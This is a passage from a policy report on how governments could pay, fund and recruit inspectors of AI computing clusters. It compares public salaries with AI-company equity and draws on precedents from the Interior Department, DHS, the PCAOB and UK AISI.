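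The average gap in this example is about $47,000 per inspector, but none of the three groups has a gap of that size. If the government gave everyone a raise of that size, it would overpay the technicians and still leave each frontier specialist about $200,000 short. The total, which covers only salaries, is small for a national government but nearly half of CAISSI's $10 million budget.

### Shares and the averages in the news

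Total compensation is salary, bonus and the yearly value of shares. Companies grant shares mainly as restricted stock units or options. A restricted stock unit is a promise of one share, which vests, meaning the employee receives it, after they stay for an agreed time. The whole grant commonly vests over four years. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, so it becomes valuable if the share price rises above that.

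Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at $83 each. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, reports from the company's filings that staff costs averaged $106,920 per employee per month, or about $1.28 million a year. That is about twice the top of Anthropic's highest salary range above, so much of it must be something other than salary, presumably shares.

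*Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) put the average employee's wealth at over $40 million in its headline. *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026) shows how such a figure arises. Anthropic had 1.77 billion shares promised under options and 1.03 billion under restricted stock units. At $83 each, they were worth $232.5 billion, or $43.9 million for each of about 5,300 employees.

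That number is a poor basis for planning recruitment. As EconoTimes notes, the filing does not show how the awards are divided among employees, and none of the restricted stock units had vested. The calculation also ignores taxes and the cost of exercising the options. That cost averages only $2.91 a share, probably because many of the options date from when the company was worth far less. Someone who joins today cannot get those terms. The awards are also very unevenly distributed, since by Fore's account at least 400 early hires would be worth $100 million or more.

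The offers to star researchers are even less useful. Kabir mentions a researcher whom Meta recruited with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion, and who left after a year. Companies make such offers to a handful of people whom they expect to improve their models. An inspector needs to understand how a cluster runs, and OpenAI's published salaries for people who run its clusters go up to $490,000. But Anthropic's share awards show that large sums also go to many employees who aren't stars, so it would be a mistake to dismiss the gap because the most famous examples are extreme.

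### One engineer over four years

The table compares pay over four years to show more clearly how much of the gap comes from shares. It covers an engineer with about ten years' experience who could work for any of six employers. The salaries used are the federal cap, the top of UK AISI's usual range, the estimated starting pay of an IAEA senior inspector and, for each company, the midpoint of one advertised range. The figures are based on the assumptions that salaries stay flat and the IAEA extends its three-year contract by a year.

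The companies don't publish the size of their share grants, so the table assumes that each engineer receives shares worth four years' salary on joining. This is probably too low for Anthropic, given its average staff costs. The table also assumes that the share price changes soon after the engineer joins and stays at the new level while the shares vest. All figures are in millions of dollars. They are before tax, except for the IAEA's pay, which is tax-free.

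| Employer and yearly salary | Salary only | With shares, price halves | With shares, price unchanged | With shares, price up 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US General Schedule, $197,200 | 0.79 | no shares | no shares | no shares |
| UK AI Security Institute, £145,000 | 0.75 | no shares | no shares | no shares |
| IAEA senior inspector, about $158,000 | 0.63 | no shares | no shares | no shares |
| Google, $253,500 | 1.01 | 1.52 | 2.03 | 2.48 |
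| OpenAI, $370,000 | 1.48 | 2.22 | 2.96 | 3.63 |
| Anthropic, $445,000 | 1.78 | 2.67 | 3.56 | 4.36 |

If Anthropic's shares became worthless, its engineer would still earn about $1 million more over four years than the federal engineer. If the share price stayed the same, the difference would be nearly $2.8 million. For the Google engineer, the difference is about $225,000 on salary alone and $1.2 million with shares. A government that matched Google's salaries would therefore close less than a fifth of the gap with Google.

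The column for a 45 percent rise reflects the actual rise in Anthropic's share price. According to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), the shares opened at $111.50 on the first day of trading and closed at $88.30 the next day. By December 4 they were about 45 percent above the offer price, or around $120, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). The four-year package of an engineer who joined when the shares cost $83 would have grown by $800,000 in about two weeks, slightly more than four years' pay at the federal cap.

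The price could fall just as quickly. MarketWatch columnist Michael Kramer expected that the stock might drift lower as more holders became free to sell. This uncertainty slightly helps a government recruit, because many people would accept a smaller amount of guaranteed cash over shares that might halve in value. An inspectorate would therefore not have to match the figures in the table dollar for dollar. It is unclear how large a discount people would accept, and engineers who have just watched their colleagues become rich may not accept one at all.

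### What an engineer gives up by leaving

The table compares pay for someone choosing between new jobs. Most people with recent frontier AI experience already work at a company, and leaving usually means losing their unvested equity.

If the Anthropic engineer in the table left for government after two years, half of the original grant of about 21,400 shares at $83 would still be unvested. The engineer would forfeit about 10,700 shares, worth $890,000 at the offer price or $1.3 million at the December price. Companies often add new grants each year, so an employee may always have some unvested equity to lose by leaving.

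People who joined when the shares were cheap can lose much more by leaving. Anthropic's unvested units average about 194,000 per employee, worth $16 million at the offer price. The distribution is unknown and most employees may hold far fewer, but even a tenth of that average is worth $1.6 million, which equals eight years' pay at the federal cap and is more than any plausible public salary could make up for.

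A company could let a departing engineer keep the unvested shares, but federal ethics rules generally bar an official who received such a special payment from working on matters involving the former employer for two years. An inspector who left Anthropic on these terms would generally be unable to inspect its clusters during that period.

Engineers keep their vested shares when they leave a company, but may have to sell them to work as inspectors. Section 208 of the US federal criminal code forbids federal employees to take part in a matter that would affect their financial interests or those of a spouse or minor child, apart from small exempt holdings. An inspector who owned shares in a developer would have to sell them or not inspect that company's data centers. Shares in a rival or a chip supplier could raise the same problem, since a finding that one company had broken a pause commitment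 might affect the others.

Section 1043 of the US tax code lets an official who must sell assets postpone the capital gains tax. The official must obtain a certificate of divestiture from the Office of Government Ethics before the sale and put the proceeds into government bonds or diversified funds within 60 days. The tax then falls due when the official sells the replacement investment. On a gain of $1 million, at the top federal rate of 20 percent, this postpones $200,000 of tax, about a year's pay at the cap.

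The relief only postpones the tax, and it does not cover the income tax that employees owe when restricted stock units vest. Experts whom an agency hires by the day usually can't use it, because the law excludes most temporary advisers. This could make it harder to fill gaps with part-time specialists, whom NIST already pays at most about $630 a day.

The engineer also gives up any later rise in the share price. Someone who sold 10,000 Anthropic shares at $88.30 on November 20 would have missed a gain of about $320,000 by December 4, but would have missed far less by selling at the opening price the day before. An official who has to sell by a deadline can't wait for a better price, and may reasonably count that as part of the cost of the job.

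Some shareholders cannot sell even if they want to. Before a company goes public, insiders and employees normally agree to a lock-up, a period when they may not sell. MarketWatch reports that Anthropic's directors, officers and current and former staff, apart from its founders, could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day. More shares can be sold from four dates between December 15 and February 2. Another 1.7 billion follow after the company reports its 2026 results, with further releases over the next year. An engineer who joined an inspectorate in December 2026 might have to stay away from Anthropic's sites for months while waiting to sell. At a company that has not gone public, there may be no ready market for the shares.

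These costs vary widely between candidates. Someone who left a lab last year has already lost their unvested shares, so they face only the ordinary pay gap and having to sell any shares they still hold. An early employee with $100 million in vested shares would have much more to sell but could live comfortably on any salary. The most expensive person to recruit is probably an engineer halfway through vesting a large share grant, who is also likely to know how the company's newest clusters work.

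## How far can a government raise inspectors' pay?

Since August 2026, a US agency has been able to pay an engineer far more than the $197,200 cap without asking Congress or the President. However, few agencies have used such powers, and those that raised pay rarely measured the results. No government can match the shares that industry employees receive, because it has no shares of its own to give and can't let an inspector own shares in a developer.

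### What any US agency can pay

Agencies need the least permission to raise pay through bonuses. They may add up to 25 percent of salary a year, or 50 percent if the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) approves (Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood, *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*). Salary and bonuses together may not exceed the rate for cabinet secretaries, which is $253,100 for 2026 (OPM director Kupor, *Critical Pay, Critical Talent, and Critical Minerals*, 2026). An engineer at the salary cap who received a 25 percent bonus would earn $246,500, close to the $253,500 midpoint of Google's salary range for similar work.

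Special salary rates raise pay for a whole occupation or area. OPM's *Special Rates Requests* lists much higher private pay as one of the grounds for them. The statute, published on govinfo, lets the lowest special rate exceed a grade's ordinary maximum by up to 30 percent but caps all special rates at $197,200. Starting pay at grade 13 could therefore rise from $90,925 to about $154,000. A special rate normally replaces locality pay, which already brings that starting pay to $133,000 around San Francisco, so the gain there would be about $21,000. An engineer there at grade 15 would gain almost nothing, because their pay reaches the cap anyway.

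Critical position pay allows higher salaries, but only for individual positions that need very rare expertise. Under the old rules, an agency could pay $253,100 only in exceptional circumstances, and a higher salary needed the President's written approval. OPM's *Critical Position Pay Authority* (2026) makes $253,100 the normal maximum and lets OPM's director approve a higher salary based on evidence of market pay.

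Agencies had hardly used the old version. The law allows 800 posts, but in 2025 OPM's authorizations covered only 65, and agencies reported only 25 people in them. In May 2026, President Trump assigned up to 400 of the 800 to national security investment programs, at up to $400,000 each, for staff such as dealmakers in critical minerals. Kupor names the Commerce Department among the likely employers, so it may soon pay people who arrange mining investments twice what it normally pays people who test AI models.

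An inspectorate could also apply for critical position pay. Kupor (2026), in *Final Regulations for Critical Position Pay Authority*, urges agencies to use the power fully, and the union NAGE reports that OPM's examples of suitable fields include information technology and data. The 100-person inspectorate in the earlier example had 40 cluster engineers and 10 frontier specialists. Paying each engineer $253,100 would come within $400 of Google's midpoint, while paying each specialist $400,000 would still be $45,000 below Anthropic's. These raises would cost about $4.3 million a year and use 50 of the roughly 335 posts still free. The law requires recipients to be "exceptionally well qualified", and OPM might doubt that all 40 engineers are. In that case, bonuses would suit most of them better.

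Even at the higher salary, each specialist would give up nearly $2 million over four years, earning $1.6 million from the government instead of nearly $3.6 million from Anthropic. The Anthropic figure relies on the earlier assumption about share grants and assumes that the share price stays the same. The higher salary would close only about 30 percent of the original gap.

Critical position pay could also expose inspectors to pressure from their own agency. Under OPM's rule, the extra money is temporary and reviewed yearly, and an employee generally can't appeal if the agency cuts it. An agency head who disliked an inspector's findings could halve that inspector's salary. A law that created an inspectorate should fix pay for the length of the appointment, or at least leave the decision to someone with no stake in the findings.

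### Agencies with their own pay laws

Congress has let several regulators pay more than the ordinary scale allows. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can pay scientific and technical staff who work on medical products up to $400,000 a year, the President's salary. A 1989 law directs bank regulators such as the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation to keep their pay comparable with one another's, and they set their own scales well above the General Schedule. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 is narrower. It lets the NRC hire a limited number of highly qualified people through a faster process and give them hiring and performance bonuses of up to $25,000 each.

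Britain's AI Security Institute exempts its research posts from the government's standard pay framework for digital, data and technology staff, on the ground that they need deep expertise in frontier AI. Britain made this exception without a special statute. The posts pay a base salary plus a technical allowance, and the government's pension contribution depends only on the base. Raising the allowance therefore costs the government less than raising the base by the same amount, but it is also worth less to the employee.

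| Means | Who may use it | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Bonuses | Most US agencies | $253,100 in total pay |
| Special salary rates | Occupations and areas that OPM approves | $197,200 |
| Critical position pay | Up to 800 posts across the US government | $253,100, or more if OPM's director approves |
| 21st Century Cures Act | FDA technical staff for medical products | $400,000 |
| Bank regulators' scales | Each bank regulator | No single figure; pay must be comparable among them |
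| ADVANCE Act | A limited number of NRC specialists | Bonuses of up to $25,000 each on top of salary |
| UK technical allowance | Specialists at UK AISI | Most offers stop at £145,000 |

The Commerce Department's AI testing center can use only the first three. Salvador and colleagues propose a new authority for "Highly Qualified AI Experts", modeled on one at the Pentagon, that would let an agency head hire up to 20 people outside the ordinary hiring and pay rules. That would be enough for the ten specialists in the example. For a larger body, Congress could reuse the FDA's provision, which has a high pay ceiling and is not subject to the 800-post limit shared across the government.

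### What higher pay did for oil and gas inspection

The Interior Department offers the best evidence because it inspects a rich industry, oil and gas, and competes with it for engineers. Within the department, the Bureau of Land Management covers drilling on land, a safety bureau inspects offshore rigs, and an ocean energy bureau handles offshore leases and plans.

*Oil and Gas* (2014), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found that 21.7 percent of the land bureau's petroleum engineers left in fiscal year 2012, while the average for all federal jobs was 9.1 percent. At the five field offices with the most drilling applications, losses averaged 21.2 percent a year between 2010 and 2012, compared with 11.4 percent elsewhere. Managers in North Dakota told GAO that new engineers in industry earned at least twice as much as the bureau's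 midlevel engineers, and that applicants for inspector jobs could earn 60 to 70 percent more in industry. Many officials reported that vacancies had reduced the number of inspections.

In 2012, Congress gave offshore geologists, geophysicists and petroleum engineers in the Gulf of Mexico region a raise of 25 percent of base pay. The raise was smaller than it sounds because it did not include locality pay. Staff at one Texas office got nothing because their existing supplement was worth more. According to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*, the ocean energy bureau used the new rate to hire 14 people but still had 15 funded vacancies.

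Managers could also pay bonuses but seldom did. The land bureau gave retention payments to none of its petroleum engineers in 2011 and to three of about 69 in 2012. GAO's *Oil and Gas Oversight* (2016) reports that the number of staff with retention payments at the land and safety bureaus then rose from 14 in 2012 to 346 in 2014. In 2015, OPM approved special rates of up to 35 percent above basic pay for key staff in 11 states. By May of that year, the ocean energy bureau said it was fully staffed, although its Gulf office reported some vacancies a few months later.

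Officials thought the money had helped, but oil prices had collapsed in the meantime and companies had stopped hiring. The special pay rates, retention payments, help with student loans and the slump all came within about three years, and the Interior Department had not tried to separate their effects.

GAO did its own analysis, using records of about 29,000 federal employees who took these types of jobs between 2003 and 2014. Each additional $1,000 of pay was associated with about 2 percent lower odds of leaving, after controlling for age, location, time in the job and the state of the energy market. At that rate, a $10,000 raise would cut a yearly quit rate of 20 percent to roughly 17 percent. Retention payments had a stronger association, but employees who accept one also sign an agreement to stay, which may matter as much as the money. The agency also did not assign raises at random,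 and GAO called its model "not definitive".

The same GAO model uses the growth of an index of energy company shares to represent demand for staff. Its coefficients imply that if the index grew about 55 percentage points faster in a year, that would cancel out the effect of a $10,000 raise. The $10,000 figure is a poor guide to AI engineers, who have far larger offers, but an inspectorate that doesn't adjust its salaries should expect to lose people whenever the industry does well.

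Interior finally reviewed its figures in 2019. GAO records that the three bureaus had more key staff overall after fiscal years 2016 to 2018. That is encouraging, but a net gain doesn't show what caused it. It also didn't solve the department's problems, since GAO's *Federal Oil and Gas* (2025) still listed Interior's oil and gas management as a high-risk program and could not determine how new staff cuts would affect its expertise.

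### Why a high ceiling did not fill Homeland Security's posts

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) went further than Interior and built a separate personnel system. DHS's *Cybersecurity Talent Management System* (2021) set the rules for hiring and pay that took effect in November 2021. Salaries could reach $255,800, the Vice President's pay at the time, and $332,100 in limited cases. Applicants had to show aptitude but did not need particular credentials.

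By August 2022 the department had hired four people through the system, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Much-hyped effort to help DHS land cyber talent is slow* (2022). Another 17 had accepted jobs and were going through background checks. The department had hoped to make 150 offers by the end of September. ExecutiveGov's *DHS CIO Eric Hysen Aims to Grow Cybersecurity Hiring Program* later reported 345 offers and 189 staff, about half of them at entry level, while almost 2,000 of the department's cybersecurity posts were vacant. Hysen, then the department's chief information officer, admitted that it had taken too long to start hiring.

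A reported 94 percent of those hired stayed for two years. That's a good rate, but it could cover only the small group who joined near the start. They may have stayed for the higher pay, for the work, or because, as beginners, they had fewer outside offers than senior engineers.

FedAgent's *DHS Hiring Practices Undermine Law Enforcement Staffing Surge* reports that the department's inspector general found the system had hired several hundred people since 2021, far short of an expected 2,000. The inspector general blamed the department's trouble hiring technical staff on inconsistent hiring practices, complicated security clearances and lower pay than in the private sector. Interior also had trouble hiring. Its offshore bureaus took an average of 182 days to hire an inspector in late 2012 and early 2013, against an OPM target of 80. An engineer with an offer from OpenAI is unlikely to wait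 that long for a government job.

Security clearances are still slow. *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the backlog at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a part of DHS that was rebuilding after staff cuts in 2025. An AI inspectorate would handle trade secrets and security information, so its staff would probably need clearances too. The inspectorate could shorten the wait by giving candidates paid training on unclassified systems in the meantime.

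CISA also ran a separate bonus program, and an audit found that some of the money went to the wrong people. The program offered 10 percent bonuses to groups of staff in eligible posts and 20 to 25 percent to individuals with unusual skills, according to MeriTalk. CISA spent more than $138 million on the bonuses between 2020 and 2024, but The Record reports that its personnel office kept no records of who received them. At least 240 ineligible people in a support office got $21,000 to $25,000 a year each, according to FedManager's *Money Meant to Retain Top Cyber Talent Was Misused by CISA*. That comes to at least $5 million a year.

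In *CISA audit sparks debate about cybersecurity pay incentives*, CISA staff told Geller that the audit lacked context and could give the administration an excuse to end a vital program. They may be right about the program's value, but CISA would struggle to prove it without records. An inspectorate could avoid this problem by tying extra pay to specific tasks, such as reading training code, and publishing how many people receive it and how many of them leave.

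### An inspectorate that pays industry rates

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the firms that audit American public companies. After the accounting fraud at Enron, Congress created it in 2002 as a nonprofit corporation outside the civil service. Its founding law requires it to pay staff at levels comparable to the private sector, so federal pay caps don't apply. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves its budget.

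This arrangement lets the board hire experienced auditors as inspectors, as an AI inspectorate would want to do with cluster engineers. It doesn't show how much the pay matters, because the board has always paid well and there is no lower-paid period for comparison. Competing on salary is also easier in auditing, because accounting firms pay mostly in cash. A salary near theirs almost matches their total pay, which would not be true for an engineer with Anthropic shares.

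Good pay didn't prevent leaks from the board either. People inside the board helped staff at KPMG, one of the largest audit firms, obtain confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An inspection schedule would be at least as useful to an AI developer, which could move a forbidden computing job before the inspector arrived.

The board's pay has also made it a political target. Its chair earned about $673,000 a year in the early 2020s, far more than the President. In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have closed the board and moved its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission, but the Senate dropped the provision on procedural grounds. Critics had other complaints about the board, so pay was at most one reason for the bill, but an agency that pays unusually high salaries has to expect political scrutiny.

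### Who should pay the inspectors?

Taxes are the simplest source of funding and give companies no direct control over the money, but the inspectorate must compete for them with every other public program. The testing center's $10 million a year would cover the salaries of about 50 people at the ordinary cap, before any spending on equipment, travel or pensions.

Many American regulators get some or all of their budgets by charging the firms they oversee. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all its budget this way, bank regulators get their money from assessments or insurance premiums, and drug companies' fees supply a large part of the FDA's budget. A regulator funded this way may be too lenient with the firms that pay its salaries.

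The Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw American savings banks, is the worst example. It depended on fees from the banks, and a bank could take its fees to a different regulator by changing its charter. Washington Mutual supplied 12 to 15 percent of the office's revenue, according to a Senate inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis. The office's examiners recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies at Washington Mutual between 2004 and 2008, but their superiors took little action before the bank failed. Congress abolished the office soon afterward. The examiners had apparently done their job, so better pay would not have solved the problem.

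The economists Roni Kisin and Asaf Manela studied changes in US bank regulators' fee schedules and found that regulators were more lenient with banks that paid higher fees. This statistical evidence is stronger than a single scandal, and it suggests that the worry is justified where a regulator's budget depends on particular firms.

The NRC's arrangement removes part of the danger, because a plant owner who dislikes an inspection can't switch regulators or cut the inspector's budget. Congress decides how much the NRC may spend before the NRC works out the fees. The industry can still lobby Congress, which told the NRC in the ADVANCE Act to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy. Congress could have done the same if taxes had paid for the NRC.

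Fees can also come with conditions. Drug companies negotiate review deadlines with the FDA when the fee law comes up for renewal every five years. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs the FDA approved just before its deadlines later had more safety problems than drugs it approved at other times. The FDA disputed their data. An AI developer might accept a fee in return for a limit on how long an inspection can delay a computing job, and that limit could do more harm than the fee.

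The audit board uses a pooled fund, which gets most of its money from a charge on public companies in proportion to their market value. The audit firms it inspects provide little of the money. An AI inspectorate could similarly spread its costs over everyone who owns a large number of AI chips, including cloud providers and banks. If it cost $50 million a year and monitored five million chips, the fee would be $10 per chip per year, compared with a price of about $31,000 for an H100 in 2025.

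Pooling would help less in AI than in auditing because a few companies own so many of the chips that one of them might still provide a quarter of the fund. The legislature would therefore need to set the budget, as Congress does for the NRC, and make the fee compulsory. It should also charge companies for the chips they own rather than the training they do, because a pause in training would otherwise cut the inspectorate's income just when its work was most important. A company could avoid a national fee by building abroad, but $10 a chip would be too little to justify moving a data center.

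Governments could instead fund an international inspectorate, as they fund the IAEA. Companies would then have no financial leverage over it, but a large country could pressure it by withholding its payment.

### Objections to paying inspectors more

Staff who don't get a raise may resent it and leave. At Interior, the land bureau obtained the 35 percent special rate for its natural resource specialists. The ocean energy bureau didn't request it for its biologists, who do similar work, because its managers didn't know they could. GAO warned that the biologists might move to the land bureau. Interior also seems to have used higher pay to address a problem that was partly about the work. GAO had found no significant gap between federal and industry pay for natural resource specialists, and some had left for other agencies where they could make more use of their training.

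Resentment over unequal pay would be stronger in an inspectorate, where a frontier specialist on $400,000 might work beside a technician on $90,000. The difference is easier to defend if it is based on outside offers and if technicians can train for the better-paid posts. Equal raises for everyone would avoid this resentment but overpay the technicians.

Cost is a more common objection. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that paying hundreds of AI security specialists competitive salaries would be too expensive for federal budgets and probably impossible under existing pay ceilings. The new critical pay rule weakens the argument about ceilings. As for the expense, OPM estimates that paying 300 to 400 investment staff $400,000 each would cost $44 million to $59 million a year more than paying them $253,100. The government has already decided that investment staff are worth this. Whether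 inspectors are is a political question, but raising pay for only ten frontier specialists would cost much less.

The most serious objection to raising pay is that companies can always pay more. If the government offers $400,000, a developer can easily afford to offer $800,000, and might even do so to get rid of a good inspector. The Interior Department's inspector general reported in 2010 that oil companies commonly recruited the Bureau of Land Management's inspectors when business was good. The bureau later estimated that finding, training and certifying a replacement took 12 to 18 months.

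A government can't match industry pay, but it needs only a few people who would accept $400,000 and would not accept $197,200. GAO's results suggest that smaller raises also keep some people who would otherwise leave. The inspector general recommended that newly certified inspectors agree to stay for a set period, and OPM's new rule lets an agency attach a service agreement to critical position pay. Such an agreement can make leaving early expensive for the inspector, although a developer that wants someone badly enough can repay the money.

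## Who would take the job for less money, and how would they be trained?

Some AI experts have already taken bigger pay cuts than a well-funded inspectorate would require. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that many staff at UK AISI, the British government's AI testing body, gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Apart from senior leaders, they now earn at most £145,000 a year. That is a cut of more than 60 percent for someone who gave up $2 million over four years, and more than 90 percent for someone who gave up $2 million a year. An inspectorate could hope for similar recruits only if it offered something they value as much.

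### Why people join UK AISI, and how long they stay

The AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, grew quickly. It reported 23 technical researchers in February 2024, had more than 30 by May, and now has over 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. There seem to be no public figures on how many candidates turned it down.

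One of those senior people was Geoffrey Irving, who had led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving gave two main reasons for moving in 2024: safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself, and very few senior researchers were doing technical work close to government policy, so one more could make a large difference. Irving had also felt uneasy at the labs, where safety work can speed up AI development as well as make it safer. The article is a recruiting piece by someone who took the job, so it doesn't show how common these motives are.

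The UK AI Security Institute's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, promises access to AI models before their release, freedom to pursue research without product pressure, chances to publish, a central London office, and some work from home. An inspector would get few of these benefits. The work would be mostly secret and repetitive, and much of it would take place in a windowless building far from a large city. However, the institute has no regulatory power and, according to The New York Times, its researchers aren't told how companies train their top models. An inspector would see how those models are trained and could have the legal authority to act on it. Some engineers would find this more attractive than research, but nobody has yet tested how many.

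There is little good data on how long people stay. Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology* gives about 100 joiners and 30 leavers in 2023–24, but these figures cover the whole department that then housed the institute. The department did not yet measure length of service. Individual cases suggest that senior people often stay for about two years. Irving started in April 2024 and announced a move back to the San Francisco area in *Reflections on AISI* in 2026. Irving gave family reasons for leaving and did not cite pay. Irving also called the institute a favorite job and said that friction with the rest of government had eased over time.

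Some staff describe the job as a "tour of duty", which suggests they never meant to stay long. Two years is enough for a research project, but it would leave an inspector who needed a year of training only one year to do inspections. An inspectorate should therefore look for people who want inspection careers and use short-term recruits mainly as specialists. It would also have to promote its career inspectors. Peter Wallich, a former adviser at the institute, says in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that rigid promotion structures frustrate technical staff.

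### How much pay people will give up

In 2004, Scott Stern compared job offers that the same young biologists had received from different employers. Firms that let scientists publish their research offered about 25 percent less than firms that did not. Because each comparison involved one person, the difference can't be due to better scientists choosing one kind of firm. But publishing also helps a scientist get the next job, so part of the discount probably reflected that benefit. Confidential inspection reports would not help an inspector's career in the same way.

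An inspectorate could recruit some of the people it needs if they would accept 25 percent less than industry pays. An engineer who could earn Google's midpoint salary of $253,500 would then accept about $190,000, slightly less than the ordinary federal cap. But if the engineer also counted the shares assumed earlier, the package after a 25 percent cut would be worth $1.5 million over four years, almost twice what the government pays at the cap. For a frontier specialist, even a $400,000 government salary would be about 55 percent less than Anthropic's package. The average engineer won't accept that, but UK AISI has shown that some people will take cuts this large.

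Higher pay could also attract people who care less about the work, though the evidence is mixed. Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and Martín Rossi studied a Mexican program that advertised the same public jobs at 5,000 pesos a month in some randomly chosen places and 3,750 in others. The higher salary drew more capable applicants who were at least as committed to public service. But in Uganda, Erika Deserranno found that applicants for a new type of health worker job took higher advertised earnings as a sign that it did less for the community. The higher figure attracted fewer of the most public-spirited people, who tended to stay longer and perform better.

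Cluster inspection would be a new job too, so applicants would have little besides the advert to judge it by, which is a reason to describe the inspector's powers and duties as fully as the salary. Neither experiment gives good reason to keep pay low, though, since both involved far smaller sums and very different work.

### Why the American offer is weaker

The American testing center, CAISI, has also attracted strong researchers. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning models at OpenAI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. But the center is small. Transformer puts UK AISI's staff at more than three times CAISI's, which would leave CAISI with a few dozen people. CAISI had about $15 million to spend in 2026, including a loan from a government technology fund on top of its $10 million budget.

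CAISI's leadership changed repeatedly in 2026. In April, the White House removed its director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Arvind Raman, who runs CAISI's parent institute, then became acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

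In October, the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. The official explanation, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), was that poor coordination with the Commerce Department made it necessary to bring the center's leaders closer to decisions on AI. Critics told ABC News that the center might now alter or mute its findings to suit the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money. That is plausible, since the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress in January that the center could use more resources (FedScoop, 2026).

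According to Transformer, the administration also stopped the center in June from publishing its assessments of models. The halt was not complete, since NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on June 16, and the center later issued draft guidance for public comment. In November, ABC News still described an end to published research.

All this makes the job less attractive to someone who would take it mainly for the work. Suppose an engineer would give up $250,000 a year to do inspections that lead to action. If there is an even chance that officials will ignore or bury the findings, the same engineer might reasonably give up only $125,000. The government would have to make up the difference in salary, and it can least afford to do that for the most expensive recruits. Burns's removal gives frontier specialists particular reason to worry, because almost all of them have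 worked for a company that some future administration may dislike.

The damage is hard to measure. ABC News mentions departures, but there is no public count of them or of candidates who lost interest. Britain has had some upheaval as well. A new government broke up UK AISI's parent department in July 2026, and Computer Weekly quotes a member of the House of Lords who feared the reorganization would take 12 months. The institute's interim director returned to the intelligence agency GCHQ soon afterward. His successor, Henry de Zoete, had helped set up the institute, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). The institute kept testing new models. A change of director probably matters less to recruits than a change in what they are allowed to find and report.

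A law could make the American offer more credible. Transformer describes a bill that would write the center's duties into statute and raise its funding to $20 million, and suggests the stability might attract talent. Salvador and colleagues likewise want Congress to protect the center's mission from political turnover. For an inspectorate, the law should also fix the director's term and require the inspectorate to publish at least a summary of each inspection, protections that would cost almost nothing.

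### Slow hiring, clearances and remote sites

Slow hiring may lose even candidates who want the job. Top AI specialists expect to start work about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The commission, which regulates hiring for the British civil service, let UK AISI fill a small number of specialist posts without the usual open competition. The institute still had to hold several technical and behavioral interviews, and the commission monitored the results before it allowed more such appointments. In the United States, hiring typically takes months, according to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025). An American inspectorate could copy the British method, but it should publish the names of people it hires this way, because closed recruitment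 would also make it easier to appoint friends of the industry.

Security clearance excludes some candidates as well as delaying others. UK AISI can hire almost any nationality for technical work, and not every post needs clearance. For posts that do, the ordinary levels usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest requires ten. American clearances are generally open only to citizens, which rules out many engineers at American AI companies. An inspectorate could reduce the problem by classifying less information. Developers' trade secrets would still need protection, but a confidentiality agreement with criminal penalties might protect a network diagram as well as a clearance would.

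Remote sites pose a different difficulty because they affect the inspector's family for as long as the posting lasts. Alexandre Mas and Amanda Pallais found that applicants for call center jobs would on average give up about 8 percent of their pay to work from home. For an engineer on $253,500, that would be about $20,000 a year, and moving to a small town in Texas is a much bigger sacrifice than commuting. Technicians are the easiest to find, since companies already employ them near their data centers. The inspectorate could base its frontier specialists in San Francisco or London and send them to a site only when a case required it.

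### Where else to look

National laboratories and other supercomputing centers are probably the best source of cluster engineers. The Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee has more than 37,000 AI-capable chips on one network. Its operators deal every day with schedulers, failed parts and users who want more computing time than they were given. Some laboratory staff already hold security clearances, and many live far from the big technology centers. However, laboratory staff lack experience with commercial training. Their machines mostly run many scientific jobs side by side, often on AMD or Intel chips, so they may never have followed one model's training for months.

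Cloud companies employ people who know the exact equipment an inspector would examine, including Nvidia's chips and networks. But these companies own many of the buildings to be inspected, so their recruits bring the same conflicts of interest as people from AI developers. They also tend to see which machines a customer rents, but not what the customer's code does. University researchers can read training code and often write it, but few have used more than a few hundred chips at once.

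Retired engineers might accept a modest salary because they have already earned enough. Some are young people who became rich at AI companies and stopped working, though they would have to sell their shares. But retired engineers' knowledge goes out of date quickly. For example, someone who left a lab in 2023 would have missed most of the growth of reinforcement learning, which is the hardest activity for an inspector to identify.

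| Source of recruits | Inspection work they suit | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Supercomputing centers and national laboratories | Job records, checkpoints, failure logs, compute totals | Long commercial training runs; often Nvidia equipment |
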